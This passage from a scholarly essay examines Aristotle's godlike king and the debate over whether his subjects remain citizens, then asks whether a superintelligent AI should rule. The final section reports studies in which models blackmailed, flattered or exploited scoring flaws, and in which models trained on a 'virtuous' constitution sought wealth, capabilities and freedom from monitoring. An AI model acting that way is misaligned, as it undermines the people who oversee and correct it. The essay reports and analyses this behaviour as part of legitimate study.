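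This is the most complete of the answers, because it explains why each side would accept the arrangement. Vander Waerdt admits that the ruler and his subjects would no longer have the same virtue or live for the same things. That fits Aristotle's statement that the man is no part of the city, but it leaves ruler and subjects with rather little of the common life that a city is supposed to be.

It is also doubtful that a hero would protect the city's leisure. If he needs great deeds to be happy, peace may not offer him enough of them, and he could be more inclined to conquest than the citizens whose ambitions he was meant to replace. He does not much resemble Aristotle's gods either. In *Nicomachean Ethics* X.8 (1178b8–22), Aristotle says that the gods contemplate, and that it would be absurd to imagine them making contracts, facing dangers or giving money away. On this account, the godlike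 king spends his life on the activities least like a god's, while his subjects come as close to a divine life as a whole city can.

### Objections to the life of leisure

Fred Miller and C. C. W. Taylor, both writing in 1995, rejected the premise Vander Waerdt's argument depends on. According to Buekenhout, they objected that Vander Waerdt identifies the best life too strictly with leisure and understates the value Aristotle places on taking part in politics. The text largely supports them. Where Aristotle ranks leisure above occupation, he says that citizens should be able to do what is necessary and useful but should do what is noble *more* (1333a41–b3), not that they should give up the rest. Keyt likewise holds that a good life for Aristotle includes both politics and philosophy.

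In Aristotle's best city, a king would give the citizens little extra leisure by ruling for them. Slaves or foreign serfs work the land and provide most of the citizens' leisure, whoever governs, while other non-citizens carry on the crafts and trades. Aristotle excludes farmers from citizenship because people need leisure "for the growth of virtue and for political activities" (1329a1–2), so he counts politics among the things that leisure is for. A citizen serves as a soldier when young, holds office in middle age and becomes a priest when old. A king would save him only part of the work of his middle years.

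Leisure does not make practical wisdom unnecessary either. In VII.15 Aristotle says that people who live at leisure among good things, like those on the islands of the blessed, especially need justice and moderation, because prosperity makes people arrogant. These virtues of character, in the strict sense, require practical wisdom. If citizens can get practical wisdom only by ruling, the king gives them leisure but deprives them of the wisdom they need to use it well. Vander Waerdt could reply that there are other ways to get it. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.8 Aristotle recognises forms of practical wisdom that concern a man's own life and his household. But if those are enough, the charge about practical wisdom was never serious, and answering it did not require a theory of leisure.

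Buekenhout also objects that Aristotle never says in the *Politics* that he is replacing Plato's philosopher-king with a hero. When Aristotle criticises the permanent rulers of the *Republic* in II.5, he complains that they are always the same people and says nothing about their being philosophers. In the same chapter he recommends "habits, philosophy, and laws" as means of making a city good. Buekenhout suggests that the philosopher's place in Aristotle's city may be that of a lawgiver, who deals with general principles, whereas a ruler has to decide particular cases. This weakens Vander Waerdt's account of Aristotle's aim, but the argument may still need a king of heroic virtue.

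Buekenhout regards his other objection to Vander Waerdt as fatal. Vander Waerdt thinks Aristotle prefers the king because the king is good for the citizens. But in Book III and in VII.3 Aristotle says that it is *just* to obey such a man and that he would suffer injustice if the others treated him as an equal, so they owe him their obedience. In VII.14 Aristotle says that permanent rule would be "better", but Buekenhout takes this to mean that if such men appeared, their permanent rule would be better, not that kingship is better than shared rule in general. He compares II.2, where Aristotle says that it is better for the same people always to rule where this is possible, and just for everyone to share in ruling where people are naturally equal.

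Buekenhout is right about the reason Aristotle gives. None of the passages on the godlike man mentions the citizens' leisure, which is a serious omission if leisure was the point. But Buekenhout goes too far when he concludes that the king's rule is not for his subjects' benefit. Kingship is supposed to be a correct constitution, which requires both a just claim to rule and a benefit to the ruled. Aristotle therefore needs some account of what the subjects gain, and Vander Waerdt at least supplies one. Carol Atack's 2015 criticism of Vander Waerdt seems fairer. She thinks he builds a model that is not in the text, and that Aristotle is exploring the idea of a king who rules by virtue without endorsing it.

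### Virtue carried too far

Three political theorists, Waller Newell in 1987, Thomas Lindsay in 1991 and Mary Nichols in 1992, had already moved in that direction. They thought Aristotle did not mean the godlike king to fit into his city. On this reading, Aristotle takes virtue's claim to rule to its extreme to show readers what is wrong with giving it no limit. The contradiction is then deliberate, and the charge that the king would destroy the community of equals is the lesson of the passage.

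Newell's "Superlative Virtue" identifies the man's political capacity with practical wisdom. This strengthens the warning, because the king's claim to rule then rests on a quality that his subjects can acquire only by ruling. The more power a city gives him in recognition of that quality, the less others can develop it. A city that cares about virtue therefore has reason to value the best man, but also reason not to give him all the power.

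Lindsay sets the godlike man against the best laws. The comparison fits the text, because the defenders of law also claim something divine for law. According to Buekenhout, Lindsay thinks of the man as a philosopher of Plato's kind, as T. A. Sinclair had done forty years earlier. Aristotle's ethics makes this unlikely. He says people call Anaxagoras and Thales wise but not practically wise, because they knew remarkable things but not what was good for them (1141b3–8). If the superior man were a philosopher like these, his wisdom would give him no more claim to office than good looks give a man to the best flute. That would limit what human excellence entitles someone to, but Aristotle says the man in III.13 is superior in political capacity, which such philosophers lacked.

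Nichols goes further and finds the idea of the godlike man incoherent. Aristotle defines virtue of character as a mean between excess and deficiency, yet he introduces this man by his "excess" of virtue. Too much courage is rashness, so on her view an excess of virtue is a contradiction in terms, and the argument for the king is a reduction to absurdity. She could have cited *Nicomachean Ethics* II.6 for support, where Aristotle says that there is no excess of courage or moderation, because the mean is in a way an extreme (1107a22–25).

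Buekenhout answers that the Greek word, *hyperbole*, can also mean superiority, and that Aristotle uses it without criticism when he describes heroic virtue. The chapter that supports Nichols also supports Buekenhout, because Aristotle says there that virtue is a mean by definition but an extreme in respect of what is best (1107a6–8). A man could therefore have the highest virtue without going beyond the mean. This defends the idea of outstanding virtue but does not explain how one man could be far above others who also had the highest virtue, the same problem that arises in the best city.

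Aristotle may well be arguing by reduction to absurdity earlier in III.13, but he does not treat the godlike man that way. In III.17, after considering the objections, he says that it is just for such a man to be king. Anyone who reads this as a warning has to suppose that Aristotle did not mean his verdict, and Buekenhout doubts that Aristotle would have repeated an absurdity in so many places.

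The warning may also apply more widely than these scholars wanted. Riesbeck points out that doubts about kingship can also apply to aristocracy, because both rest on the principle that office should go to those who can use it best. If that principle becomes absurd when it favours one man, a democrat can ask why anyone should trust it when it favours a few. Aristotle relies on it again in Book VII, where he gives the offices of his best city to older men because they have practical wisdom.

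## Attempts to reconcile kingship with citizenship since 1995

Vander Waerdt thought that the subjects of a godlike king would gain by giving up politics. Since Miller and Taylor criticised that view in 1995, much of the discussion has been about whether these subjects would still be citizens. If they were not, a city that obeyed the godlike man would stop being a city. But to be citizens they must have some share in ruling, and it is hard to see what share remains when one man has authority over everything.

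Aristotle has another reason to want the king's subjects to be citizens. He says in III.13 that what is correct serves the benefit of the whole city and the common benefit of its citizens (1283b40–42). If the king were the only citizen, this common benefit would be his own, and a king who ruled for it would be a tyrant.

### Citizens with a smaller share

Riesbeck makes the fullest case that the king's subjects would remain citizens. In *Monarchy and political community in Aristotle's Politics*, he describes kingship as an arrangement in which free citizens willingly give one man supreme authority "without themselves ceasing to share in rule". The argument of his 2016 book runs roughly as follows:

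1. Justice forbids anyone to rule free people as mere instruments for someone else's good.
2. Deviant constitutions do exactly this. They are despotic where they should be political.
3. Kingship is a correct constitution, so a king must rule his subjects politically, as free people.
4. Free people under political rule have a share in ruling.
5. Such shares can be larger or smaller, and a citizen need not belong to the body with the highest authority.
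6. A king can therefore have the highest authority while his subjects remain citizens with smaller shares.

Riesbeck's argument depends most on the fifth step. He argues that Aristotle distinguishes having a share in rule from having a particular degree of authority, whereas readers who find a contradiction in Aristotle usually assume that the citizens and the rulers have to be the same people. Aristotle's example of Solon, the early Athenian lawgiver, supports the distinction. Solon let the common people elect officials and examine their conduct but did not let them hold office individually (III.11, 1281b32–34), and they were still citizens.

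Filotas (2015), in *Aristotle on Rule in Personal Relationships*, reaches a similar view about rule in general. Filotas argues that nature and convention give people varying degrees of authority over different matters, although Aristotle can seem to recognise only ruling and obeying. A good ruler therefore has to know when to trust others and delegate. In marriage, as Aristotle understands it, the husband always rules, but the wife makes a real contribution to what they do together. This shows that permanent rule need not make the other party passive, but not that the other party is a citizen, since Aristotle gave women no share in office.

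On Riesbeck's account, no law can bind the king and no office can rank above his, but there can be lesser offices. His subjects would put policy into effect and consent to his reign, but they would not make "the most general decisions of law and policy". Riesbeck writes "total kingship" instead of the usual translation, "absolute kingship", because "absolute" might suggest that nobody else takes part in ruling or that the king's authority is unconditional.

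According to Lockwood's review of Riesbeck's book, Riesbeck concludes that taking part in politics is not a necessary part of human well-being. Riesbeck thinks justice requires that free men have a share in rule, whether or not they need it to live well. A king who gave them small shares could therefore treat them justly without depriving them of a good life.

### "Simply and not by turns"

The hardest line for Riesbeck comes near the end of III.17, where Aristotle concludes that everyone should obey the superior man and that he should have authority "simply and not by turns" (1288a28–29). "Not by turns" means only that the king has no fixed term, so others could still hold lesser offices. "Simply" seems to leave nothing for anyone else, but it need not, because Aristotle's word for having authority, *kyrios*, means roughly being in charge, and someone can be in charge of everything without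 doing everything. In democratic Athens, for example, the people were in charge of the whole city, yet it had hundreds of officials.

The comparison with Athens fails at one point, because a king's official has no part in the authority above him, whereas an Athenian official was one of the people who had authority over him and could vote in their assembly.

Suppose the king appoints fifty judges. If their verdicts stand even when he disagrees, they clearly share in judging and count as citizens by Aristotle's definition, but the king no longer has authority over everything. If he can overturn any verdict, his authority is complete, but the judges keep theirs only as long as he pleases, and it is doubtful whether this gives them the right to judge that citizenship requires. Riesbeck's idea of degrees works best for a case in between, where the king could overturn verdicts but almost always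 lets them stand. The judges would then do real work and might acquire practical wisdom from it. Riesbeck can therefore explain more easily how the subjects might become wise than how they remain citizens.

A reviewer of Riesbeck's book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* raised the related worry that people who only carry out what the king has begun may be following rules rather than sharing in rule. The Greek verb for ruling, *archein*, also means to begin something. The reviewer added that if citizenship can amount to no more than this under a king, it could do so under any constitution.

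The subjects' consent does not remove the difficulty. Riesbeck emphasizes Aristotle's view that a king rules willing subjects. But barbarian kings also rule willing subjects, as Riesbeck notes, and Aristotle still considers their rule despotic, so willingness cannot be enough to make someone a citizen. The reviewer also found it hard to believe that Aristotle would let the justice of a law depend partly on how its subjects regard it, which is a modern liberal idea.

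Riesbeck finds more support in the argument of III.16 that a king's helpers are his friends and therefore his equals. Buekenhout objects that this argument belongs to the opponents of kingship and that, even if Aristotle accepted it, it would not show that a true kingship is political, because a city where the king's helpers have an equal right to rule is no longer a true kingship. This objection seems right. The opponents wanted to embarrass the supporters of kingship, and they could do so only if sharing power with equals was incompatible with being a king.

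Bruno Langmeier argued in 2018 that absolute kingship resembles political constitutions because both are lawful. He could point to the statement in III.13 that men of surpassing virtue are themselves a law. Buekenhout replies that the laws have authority over the rulers in a political constitution, while an absolute king has authority over the laws.

In *All the King's Men (and Citizens)*, Rosler (2018) critically discusses the same two issues, sharing in rule and the king's relation to law, and points out how modest Riesbeck's claims are. Riesbeck says that his reading makes the ambiguities in words such as "citizen" and "rule" less surprising than other readings do, not that it removes them or that it is the only plausible reading. The example of the fifty judges suggests that he cannot claim much more.

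### A different kind of rule

Buekenhout thinks the king's subjects would no longer be citizens, and that Aristotle wanted his readers to notice this. At the start of the *Politics*, Aristotle rejects the view that a statesman, a king, the head of a household and a master of slaves differ only in how many people they rule. The visitor in Plato's *Statesman* holds this view, saying that a large household is no different from a small city as far as ruling goes, and that one science covers all these kinds of rule (258e–259c). Aristotle replies that these rulers differ in kind. He describes the king as someone who rules alone, and the statesman as someone who takes turns ruling and obeying (1252a14–16).

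Aristotle goes on to discuss masters and heads of households in Book I, but he doesn't discuss kings until Book III. Buekenhout suggests that the passages on the godlike man complete this plan by showing how kingly rule differs from political rule. All of them contrast the superior man with people who share office. Aristotle describes shared rule just before he introduces the superior man in III.13 and VII.3, and just afterwards in VII.14. On this reading, the apparent contradiction is the point of the passages. A man like a god would deserve to rule, but a city under him would no longer be the community of equals that Aristotle has been describing.

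This does not make kingship better than shared rule. Aristotle presents the godlike man's kingship as a form of the best constitution, and it is not political. Buekenhout points out that this shows only that *some* forms of the best constitution are not political, so others may be. At the end of Book III, Aristotle says that the best constitution is the one that the best people manage, whether they are one man, a family or a larger number who can both rule and obey (1288a32–37). Buekenhout takes the larger number to be an aristocracy. Kingship and aristocracy are therefore two forms of the best constitution, and a city should have the one that suits its people.

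One difficulty is that Aristotle twice credits the godlike man with "political" capacity. He also says that a people suited to kingship produces a family outstanding in virtue for "political leadership" (1288a9). Buekenhout answers that "political" has a wide sense, covering everything to do with the good of a city, and a narrow one, covering only rule among equals. His evidence is good, since two lines later Aristotle describes the leaders of an aristocracy as fit for "political *rule*" (1288a11–12), his usual phrase for the narrow sense.

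Aristotle also says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that only one constitution is by nature the best everywhere (1135a5), which seems to leave no room for two. Buekenhout could answer that this constitution is rule by the best people, and that it can take either form. But Aristotle also says, at the end of Book III of the *Politics*, that almost the same education produces a statesman and a king, which puts him closer to Plato's single science of ruling than Buekenhout's account suggests.

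It is also unclear why Aristotle would say that everyone should gladly obey the godlike man if he only wanted to illustrate a distinction, since describing such a king would have been enough. Buekenhout criticises Vander Waerdt for attributing to Aristotle an aim he never states in the text, but Buekenhout's own proposal is open to the same criticism, because Aristotle does not mention Plato's mistake in any of the passages on the godlike man.

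Buekenhout accepts that such a king would bring the city to an end as a political community. This is consistent, but it conflicts with II.2, where Aristotle objects to Plato's wish to make the city as unified as possible. Aristotle argues that a city made more and more unified would turn into a household and then into a single person, and that nobody should do this even if he could, because it would destroy the city (1261a21–22). It is strange that he recommends obeying the godlike man if that also destroys the city. Valéry Laurand offers a way out by placing the godlike king above politics, whereas the early kings came before it. The city would then have been surpassed, which is perhaps not the same as being destroyed, but its members would still have lost their share in it.

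### The king as a source of order

Carol Atack's 2015 article on absolute kingship makes the problem look less like a flaw in Aristotle's theory. She sets Book III against earlier Greek writing about kings, especially by Herodotus, Xenophon and Isocrates. These writers treated the king both as a model of virtue and as the source and guarantor of order, who connected the city with the universe. Xenophon's Cyrus thought of a good ruler as a law that can see, because such a ruler notices and punishes offenders. Aristotle's statement that godlike men are themselves a law is similar.

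Both ways of thinking separate the king from the citizens. If a king gives the city its order, one can ask whether he is part of the city, as one can ask whether a god who orders the universe is part of the universe. Atack connects this question with Aristotle's puzzle about parts and wholes in III.17. She thinks Aristotle is only exploring this model. If so, he does not need to explain how the king's subjects can be citizens, because the model shows, among other things, how hard that is to explain.

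Aristotle's other works make this reading attractive. In Book XII of the *Metaphysics*, he compares the universe to an army, whose good lies partly in its order but more in its general, because the order depends on him. He ends the book with a line from Homer, that the rule of many is not good and there should be one ruler. He quotes Homer on this again in Book IV of the *Politics*, but there he says it is unclear what kind of rule Homer meant (1292a13–15). In VII.4 he says that giving order to an excessively large population would be a task for the divine power that holds the universe together (1326a31–33). Aristotle evidently knew the comparison between a king and a cosmic ruler well, but he was much more cautious about applying it to a city than to the universe.

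In a later book, Atack reads Aristotle as using absolute kingship as a counterfactual to examine what a city gains in knowledge and judgement when many people govern it. Imagining one man who could judge better than all of them shows how much such a man would have to know.

None of this overturns III.17, where Aristotle concludes, after the debate is over, that *if* such a man appears, it is just for him to be king. Aristotle could use this counterfactual to learn about democracy and still believe that it is true. Atack's reading explains why Aristotle might leave the position of the subjects unsettled, but Aristotle would have to settle it before telling any actual people to obey.

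### Ranking the king against shared rule

Whether kingship can be reconciled with citizenship matters more if Aristotle thinks kingship better than any constitution with citizens than if he treats it only as an oddity. His statements on its rank conflict. He calls kingship the best constitution in *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.10 and "the first and most divine" in *Politics* IV.2 (1289a40). But in *Politics* III.15 he prefers aristocracy, if a city can find enough men equal in virtue, and in the *Eudemian Ethics* he seems to call aristocracy the best (1241b37), although some translators leave the word out.

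Richard Kraut suggested in 2002 that kingship ranks higher because it is more efficient, since several rulers may disagree and a single ruler cannot. Buekenhout replies that in III.15 Aristotle imagines an aristocracy whose members are all equally virtuous and harder to corrupt than one man. But Kraut's worry was about disagreement, not corruption, and equally virtuous men can still disagree about whether to go to war. The more serious problem for Kraut is that Aristotle never gives efficiency as his reason.

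Buekenhout traces the ranking of constitutions in IV.2 to Plato, who put lawful kingship first among the six ordinary constitutions because it most resembles his seventh, the rule of knowledge. Aristotle kept the order but dropped the seventh constitution, and with it Plato's reason for putting kingship first. Buekenhout thinks Aristotle may have relied instead on the argument that the best constitution must be the opposite of tyranny. If so, his praise of kingship reflects his dislike of tyranny more than a view about what citizens should give up.

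Clifford Bates, in *Aristotle's "Best Regime"* (2003), takes the opposite view from Kraut on the purpose of Book III as a whole. In *Ranking the Regimes in Aristotle's Politics*, Mittiga (2020) counts Bates among the scholars who read it as a defence of democracy or polity, and Kraut among those who think it favours kingship and aristocracy. On Bates's reading, the chapters on the king test the case for shared rule under law, whereas on Kraut's they continue an argument that rule belongs to the best people, however few they are.

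Mittiga tries to settle the ranking with four principles that he finds in Aristotle's judgements about constitutions:

| Principle | How a king does by it |
|---|---|
| Virtue has the highest claim to rule | Very well, if he is the most virtuous |
| More virtuous citizens are better than fewer | Badly |
| Equals should have equal shares | Well only if he has no equals |
| A constitution should be stable | Uncertain |

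The first column gives Mittiga's principles in plain words, and the second applies them to the godlike man. Mittiga himself ranks the aristocracy of Books VII and VIII highest, since all its citizens are virtuous and share power equally. He ranks mixed aristocracies next, then polity, then unmixed aristocracy, and finally kingship, because it has fewer virtuous people than unmixed aristocracy. He doubts that the rule of a godlike man counts as a constitution at all. Thomas Pangle had earlier concluded the opposite from VII.14, that the godlike king's rule is superior to every other constitution and the city of Books VII and VIII is only the best *republican* one.

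Aristotle supports the second principle in VII.13, where he says that it is better for every citizen to be good individually than for the citizens to be good only as a body (1332a36–38). But the principle can count against the king only if his subjects lack virtue, and Riesbeck denies that they do. Mittiga's list also differs greatly from *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.10, where Aristotle ranks kingship first and the rule of the many last among the three good constitutions, so a ranking consistent with Aristotle's principles may have to contradict some of his explicit rankings.

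Several recent scholars therefore treat the ranking as conditional. Oliveira (2019), in *The Aristotelian Theory of Regimes and the Problem of Kingship in Politics*, argues that kingship can be the best form of government under certain circumstances. A Classics for All notice of the 2023 paperback of Filotas's book finds the reconciliation in VII.14, which it takes to mean that kingship is ideal if the king and his ministers are vastly superior, while political rule is best in the ordinary world. The notice adds the superior ministers. Aristotle does not describe the king's ministers as godlike, and the king's need for ordinary ones was among the objections in III.16.

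Starting from the same condition, Filotas reaches the less comfortable conclusion that Aristotle thinks people share rule because of their limitations, above all because they cannot judge their own worth accurately. More godlike beings would not need political equality and would be better off in a hierarchy. This explains why Aristotle can firmly recommend taking turns and still rank kingship first. But it does not quite justify the king of III.13, because he lives among ordinary people, who would still judge their own worth, and his, poorly. The reason for sharing office would therefore still apply to everyone but him.

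Lawgivers can move a city towards the best aristocracy of Books VII and VIII by educating more of its people well, but Riesbeck denies that they should try to approximate kingship. Giving a fairly good man the powers of a godlike one would bring a city closer to tyranny than to the ideal. Riesbeck also thinks Aristotle's account partly serves to undermine the pretensions of actual monarchs.

### The case for dropping the king

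Bielskis agrees with Buekenhout that subjects of a king are not citizens in the full sense, but he criticizes Aristotle for praising a constitution that denies them full citizenship. Aristotle defines a city as a community of similar people who aim at the best possible life, which he defines as the full exercise of virtue (1328a35–38). Since practical wisdom belongs to rulers, only a polity gives all its citizens the chance to exercise virtue fully. Bielskis concludes that polity is the best constitution and that Aristotle had no good grounds for putting monarchy first.

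Bielskis also appeals to friendship, which Aristotle thinks a city needs. In IV.11 Aristotle warns that when some people know only how to command and others only how to obey, they form a city of masters and slaves, full of contempt and envy and very far from friendship (1295b19–25). He is writing about the very rich and the very poor, and the warning does not transfer directly to a good king, who would not despise his subjects as spoiled rich men do. But Bielskis is right that a king who never obeys anyone and subjects who never rule have little in common to build a friendship on.

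His most useful argument is that monarchy need not be the best constitution even if the best man ought to rule wherever he appears, because a city with many excellent people would be better still. Aristotle could accept this without withdrawing what he says about the godlike man, since what a people should do when such a man lives among them is a different question from what sort of people a lawgiver should hope for. This removes some of the conflict between III.13 and the preference for aristocracy in III.15, but it does not account for the claim in Nicomachean Ethics VIII.10 that kingship is simply the best constitution.

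Bielskis openly follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre in wanting to rescue Aristotle from himself, and asks what Aristotle's main principles imply, even where Aristotle says something different. His conclusion is therefore a criticism of Aristotle more than an interpretation. The criticism also has a gap, because Aristotle expects only military virtue from the citizens of a polity. The well-educated citizens Bielskis describes belong more naturally in the best city of Books VII and VIII, which he criticises for excluding workers and women.

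### The lines still in dispute

Scholars on every side now accept that Aristotle considers one-man rule unjust among equals, and that the godlike man would be a rare exception. According to Buekenhout, they also generally recognise that this man is not a Platonic philosopher-king. They still disagree about what happens to everyone else when he rules, because of a few lines in the text.

In I.12, Aristotle says that a man rules his wife "politically" and his children "as a king" (1259a39–b1), though he admits that husbands and wives do not take turns at ruling. The sentence contrasts political rule with a king's, as Buekenhout's account requires, although it might seem to support Riesbeck by calling a permanent form of rule political. It also likens a king's subjects to children, whom Aristotle elsewhere calls citizens only in an incomplete sense (1278a4–6). That may be the closest he comes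 to describing the subjects' position, but unlike children, the subjects of a king for life will never take a turn at ruling.

The other line is Aristotle's statement in III.13 that men of surpassing virtue are no longer part of the city (1284a8). Buekenhout takes it as a sign that the king's rule lies outside politics. Yet Aristotle excludes only the superior men, and at the end of the chapter he describes such men as kings "in their cities" (1284b33). The others could then still make up a city, with a ruler who does not belong to it. But that ruler would hold the city's highest office, which Aristotle's definition of a citizen does not allow for someone outside the city.

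## Should a superhuman artificial intellect rule or be kept from power?

Aristotle's godlike man would rule a city without quite belonging to it. An artificial intelligence (AI) that governed people would be more literally an outsider, since it would not be human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Several writers have asked whether such a system should have authority over people, and some use Aristotle to answer.

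### Writers who have raised the question

The closest use of Book III comes from Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a paper for a workshop in January 2026. Inoue takes three futures that researchers have described and classifies them by Aristotle's two questions, how many rule and for whose benefit:

| Future | If rule serves the common good | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
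| One system, or the organisation controlling it, has overwhelming intelligence | Philosopher-king, monarchy | Tyranny |
| A few rival states or companies have such systems | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many AI systems, people and institutions depend on one another | Polity, timocracy | Mob rule |

"Timocracy" is another name for polity in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and the philosopher-king comes from Plato. Rule by a single system counts as good if its makers succeed in aligning it, or giving it aims that fit human values. Inoue prefers the third future, in which systems depend on one another, because they would then have reason to keep the arrangement stable. A system that needs nobody would not have this reason, and Aristotle said that anyone who needs nobody is a beast or a god. The classification also does not cover the hardest part of Book III, where Aristotle thinks it unjust for a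 king to rule his equals even if he serves the common good and so has a correct constitution.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues, without drawing on Aristotle, that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To test what happens without that assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent system that sincerely tries to do its job. A constitution limits it to a narrow task, such as checking that states comply with treaties. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically.

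Even this modest ruler fails four of Rost's six requirements. Citizens could not follow its reasons or effectively contest its decisions, its remit would tend to grow, and too much would depend on one system. Technical progress might make it possible to meet the other two, which are that the system can be held to account and corrected. The failures should be worse for a system with the far greater power of an absolute king, who has authority over everything. One might object that a test drawn from democratic theory was bound to reject a superhuman ruler. Rost replies that central banks largely pass on accountability, even though voters do not elect their officials. That shows the test can distinguish between institutions, but it would not persuade Aristotle, who never asks whether subjects can contest a king's decisions.

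Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, draw on Aristotle most fully. They want people to treat AI systems as "intelligent tools" and never as fellow citizens. Aristotle imagined such tools in *Politics* I.4, where he says that masters would not need slaves if shuttles wove by themselves and other tools did their own work, like the tripods of Hephaestus. The Cosmos Institute's *For Aristotle, being realistic about the promise of AI* notes that he neither condemned slavery nor called for machines to replace it. *Aristotle on AI*, a working paper on a Duke University site, infers that he would want humanity to rule AI as a master rules a slave. Ober and Tasioulas regard his defence of slavery as a warning. In their view, anyone who uses a being with a humanlike intellect as a tool risks repeating his mistake, so they advise against creating such beings.

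In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) objects even to a benevolent superintelligence. Sparrow begins with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who remarked in 1970 that if computers took control they might keep people as pets, "if we're lucky". Sparrow follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. On this view, a kind owner still dominates a pet, and a friendly superintelligence would still leave people unfree.

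Sparrow does not mention Aristotle, but this argument against unchecked power would also apply to the godlike king. Aristotle distinguishes a king from a master by whose interests he serves, so a perfectly virtuous ruler counts as a king even if nobody could resist him. Sparrow and Pettit would still object to him because the people under him could not stop him.

Inoue, Rost and Sparrow do not test whether an AI system meets Aristotle's conditions for the godlike man. Doing so requires extrapolating from his text, and any conclusion not attributed to a named author is such an extrapolation.

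### Virtue and not intelligence alone

Aristotle would not make anyone king for being clever, because cleverness serves bad ends as readily as good ones. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) makes a similar criticism of what it calls the temptation of AI governance. Supporters of AI governance assume too quickly that a system that sees more also judges better. A system may detect more errors than people can, but deciding which errors matter is a different task, and detecting them gives the system no authority to decide. Its training has also biased what it notices.

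An AI ruler would nevertheless escape several objections to human kings. It would have no sons to favour, it could watch every department at once, and it could give each case the individual attention that Plato said no law could give. In III.16, Aristotle reports that the defenders of law praised it as intelligence without desire. An AI ruler would differ from the law they praised, which people can read in advance and which stays the same until someone amends it. A system that pursues goals also has something that works like desire, and some systems have something that works like emotion.

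In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) discusses experiments on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal patterns that represent emotions. By altering these patterns, they changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered people, or exploited flaws in how a task was scored. Zare accepts that the model has functional emotions, without inferring that it feels anything, but denies that they give it character in Aristotle's sense, a stable set of dispositions.

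According to Zare, the system would need three more things to have character: a body, or something similar to regulate, so that events could go well or badly for it; a continuous history; and a model of itself that tied this history to lasting values. The first requirement would exclude Aristotle's gods, but he did not credit them with virtues of character either. Zare adds that a system could meet all three requirements and still organise itself around indefensible ends. Answers that please an evaluator are poor evidence of virtue because they do not show how the system would behave under pressure or with different incentives.

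Ober and Tasioulas think that a being with a different nature would have a different morality, and they mention the Olympian gods, whose behaviour is often grotesque by human standards. On this view, an AI system could be like a god among human beings and act like Zeus. It might still know what is good for people, much as a vet knows what is good for a horse. But Aristotle's king must also care about the good of his subjects, and a system could know what is good for people without caring about it.

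In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tried to train a version of Aristotelian virtue into AI models. They wrote three "constitutions", or sets of principles. The first described a virtuous agent in Aristotelian terms. The second drew on Aristotle's account of the natural slave and taught acceptance of human authority. The third was a general list of principles for being helpful and harmless. For each constitution, a model criticised and rewrote answers to fit the principles, and the researchers trained their models on the rewritten answers.

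They then tested the models for two kinds of danger. The first was willingness to help a user do harm, for example by making weapons or spreading misinformation. The second was behaviour that would threaten humanity if the system were very powerful, such as seeking wealth, new capabilities or freedom from monitoring. The virtuous models did especially well on the first test, but they did worse on the second as they received more training. The subordinate models sought power least and were the easiest to misuse.

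This may reflect the constitution more than virtue. As Del Pinal and colleagues describe it, the virtuous constitution emphasises autonomy, self-worth and dignity, so it is unsurprising that models trained on it valued independence. Aristotle also expects a good citizen to know how to obey, and in VII.3 he condemns people who seize power over their equals. A model also trained on those passages might behave differently. The result for the subordinate models is harder to dismiss. A system that defers to people will also defer to bad people, and Aristotle's natural slave has no judgement of his own that would let him refuse them.

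Some people who know these models well, including Evan Hubinger (evhub), a safety researcher at Anthropic, think their values already compare favourably with human ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger wrote that choosing between what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection and what a median human would want is a close call, and that Claude would probably win. But nobody proposes making the median human an absolute king, so this comparison doesn't justify giving Claude that power. Hubinger also remains very worried about the alignment of future models, which would include any superhuman ruler.

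### For whose benefit?

A system could fail to serve the common good by pursuing goals of its own, which is Inoue's tyranny. It could also fail by serving the company or government that controlled it. The system would then be an instrument of rule, and the real constitution would be an oligarchy or a tyranny of the system's owners. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* warns of a similar outcome, in which people who hand government to AI cannot audit its judgements, and the ability to correct mistakes ends up with developers and operators. Aristotle's argument would then justify the owners' rule only if they had surpassing virtue, which is a much less attractive claim.

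Even if a system cared only about people's welfare and governed well, Ober and Tasioulas would object, because they think people flourish partly by reasoning together about what is just. They want AI to help people work and deliberate, not to systematically replace valuable human activity, including politics. Mill objected to the good despot for the same reason.

A supporter of AI government could borrow Vander Waerdt's answer, that a king frees his subjects for something better than politics. That answer was weak for Aristotle's city, where slaves already provided most of the citizens' leisure. Machines that did all the necessary work would provide leisure for everyone, whoever governed. They would also remove Aristotle's reason for excluding labourers from citizenship, which was that a labouring life left no room for virtue. Tools like the tripods of Hephaestus therefore strengthen the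 case for sharing government widely, a conclusion that Aristotle's premises support although he did not draw it.

### Better than everyone together

On Riesbeck's reading, the godlike king has to govern better than any group, even one that includes him. By the same standard, an AI ruler would have to govern better than people who have AI of their own.

That makes the standard harder to reach, because AI can improve the judgement of groups. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes platforms such as Polis, where participants write statements and vote on one another's, and an algorithm picks out statements endorsed by people who otherwise disagree. Language models can now also summarise what large numbers of people have written in their own words, including the disagreements that remain. Such tools could let far larger crowds pool their judgement as Aristotle's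 audiences do in III.11. Revel and Pénigaud recommend using the results as a guide and warn against treating them as binding decisions, since a group has no single will for a machine to discover.

People could also use the superior system itself as an adviser. They would then have everything it knows, plus the right to refuse its advice. Whether that right helps depends on how often they use it badly. Suppose that an assembly can block a system's proposals. The veto improves government if

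(1 − *p*) × *c* × *H* > *p* × *b* × *G*

Here *p* is the share of proposals that are good, *c* is the share of bad ones the assembly catches, and *b* is the share of good ones it blocks by mistake. *H* is the harm a bad proposal would do, and *G* is the benefit of a good one.

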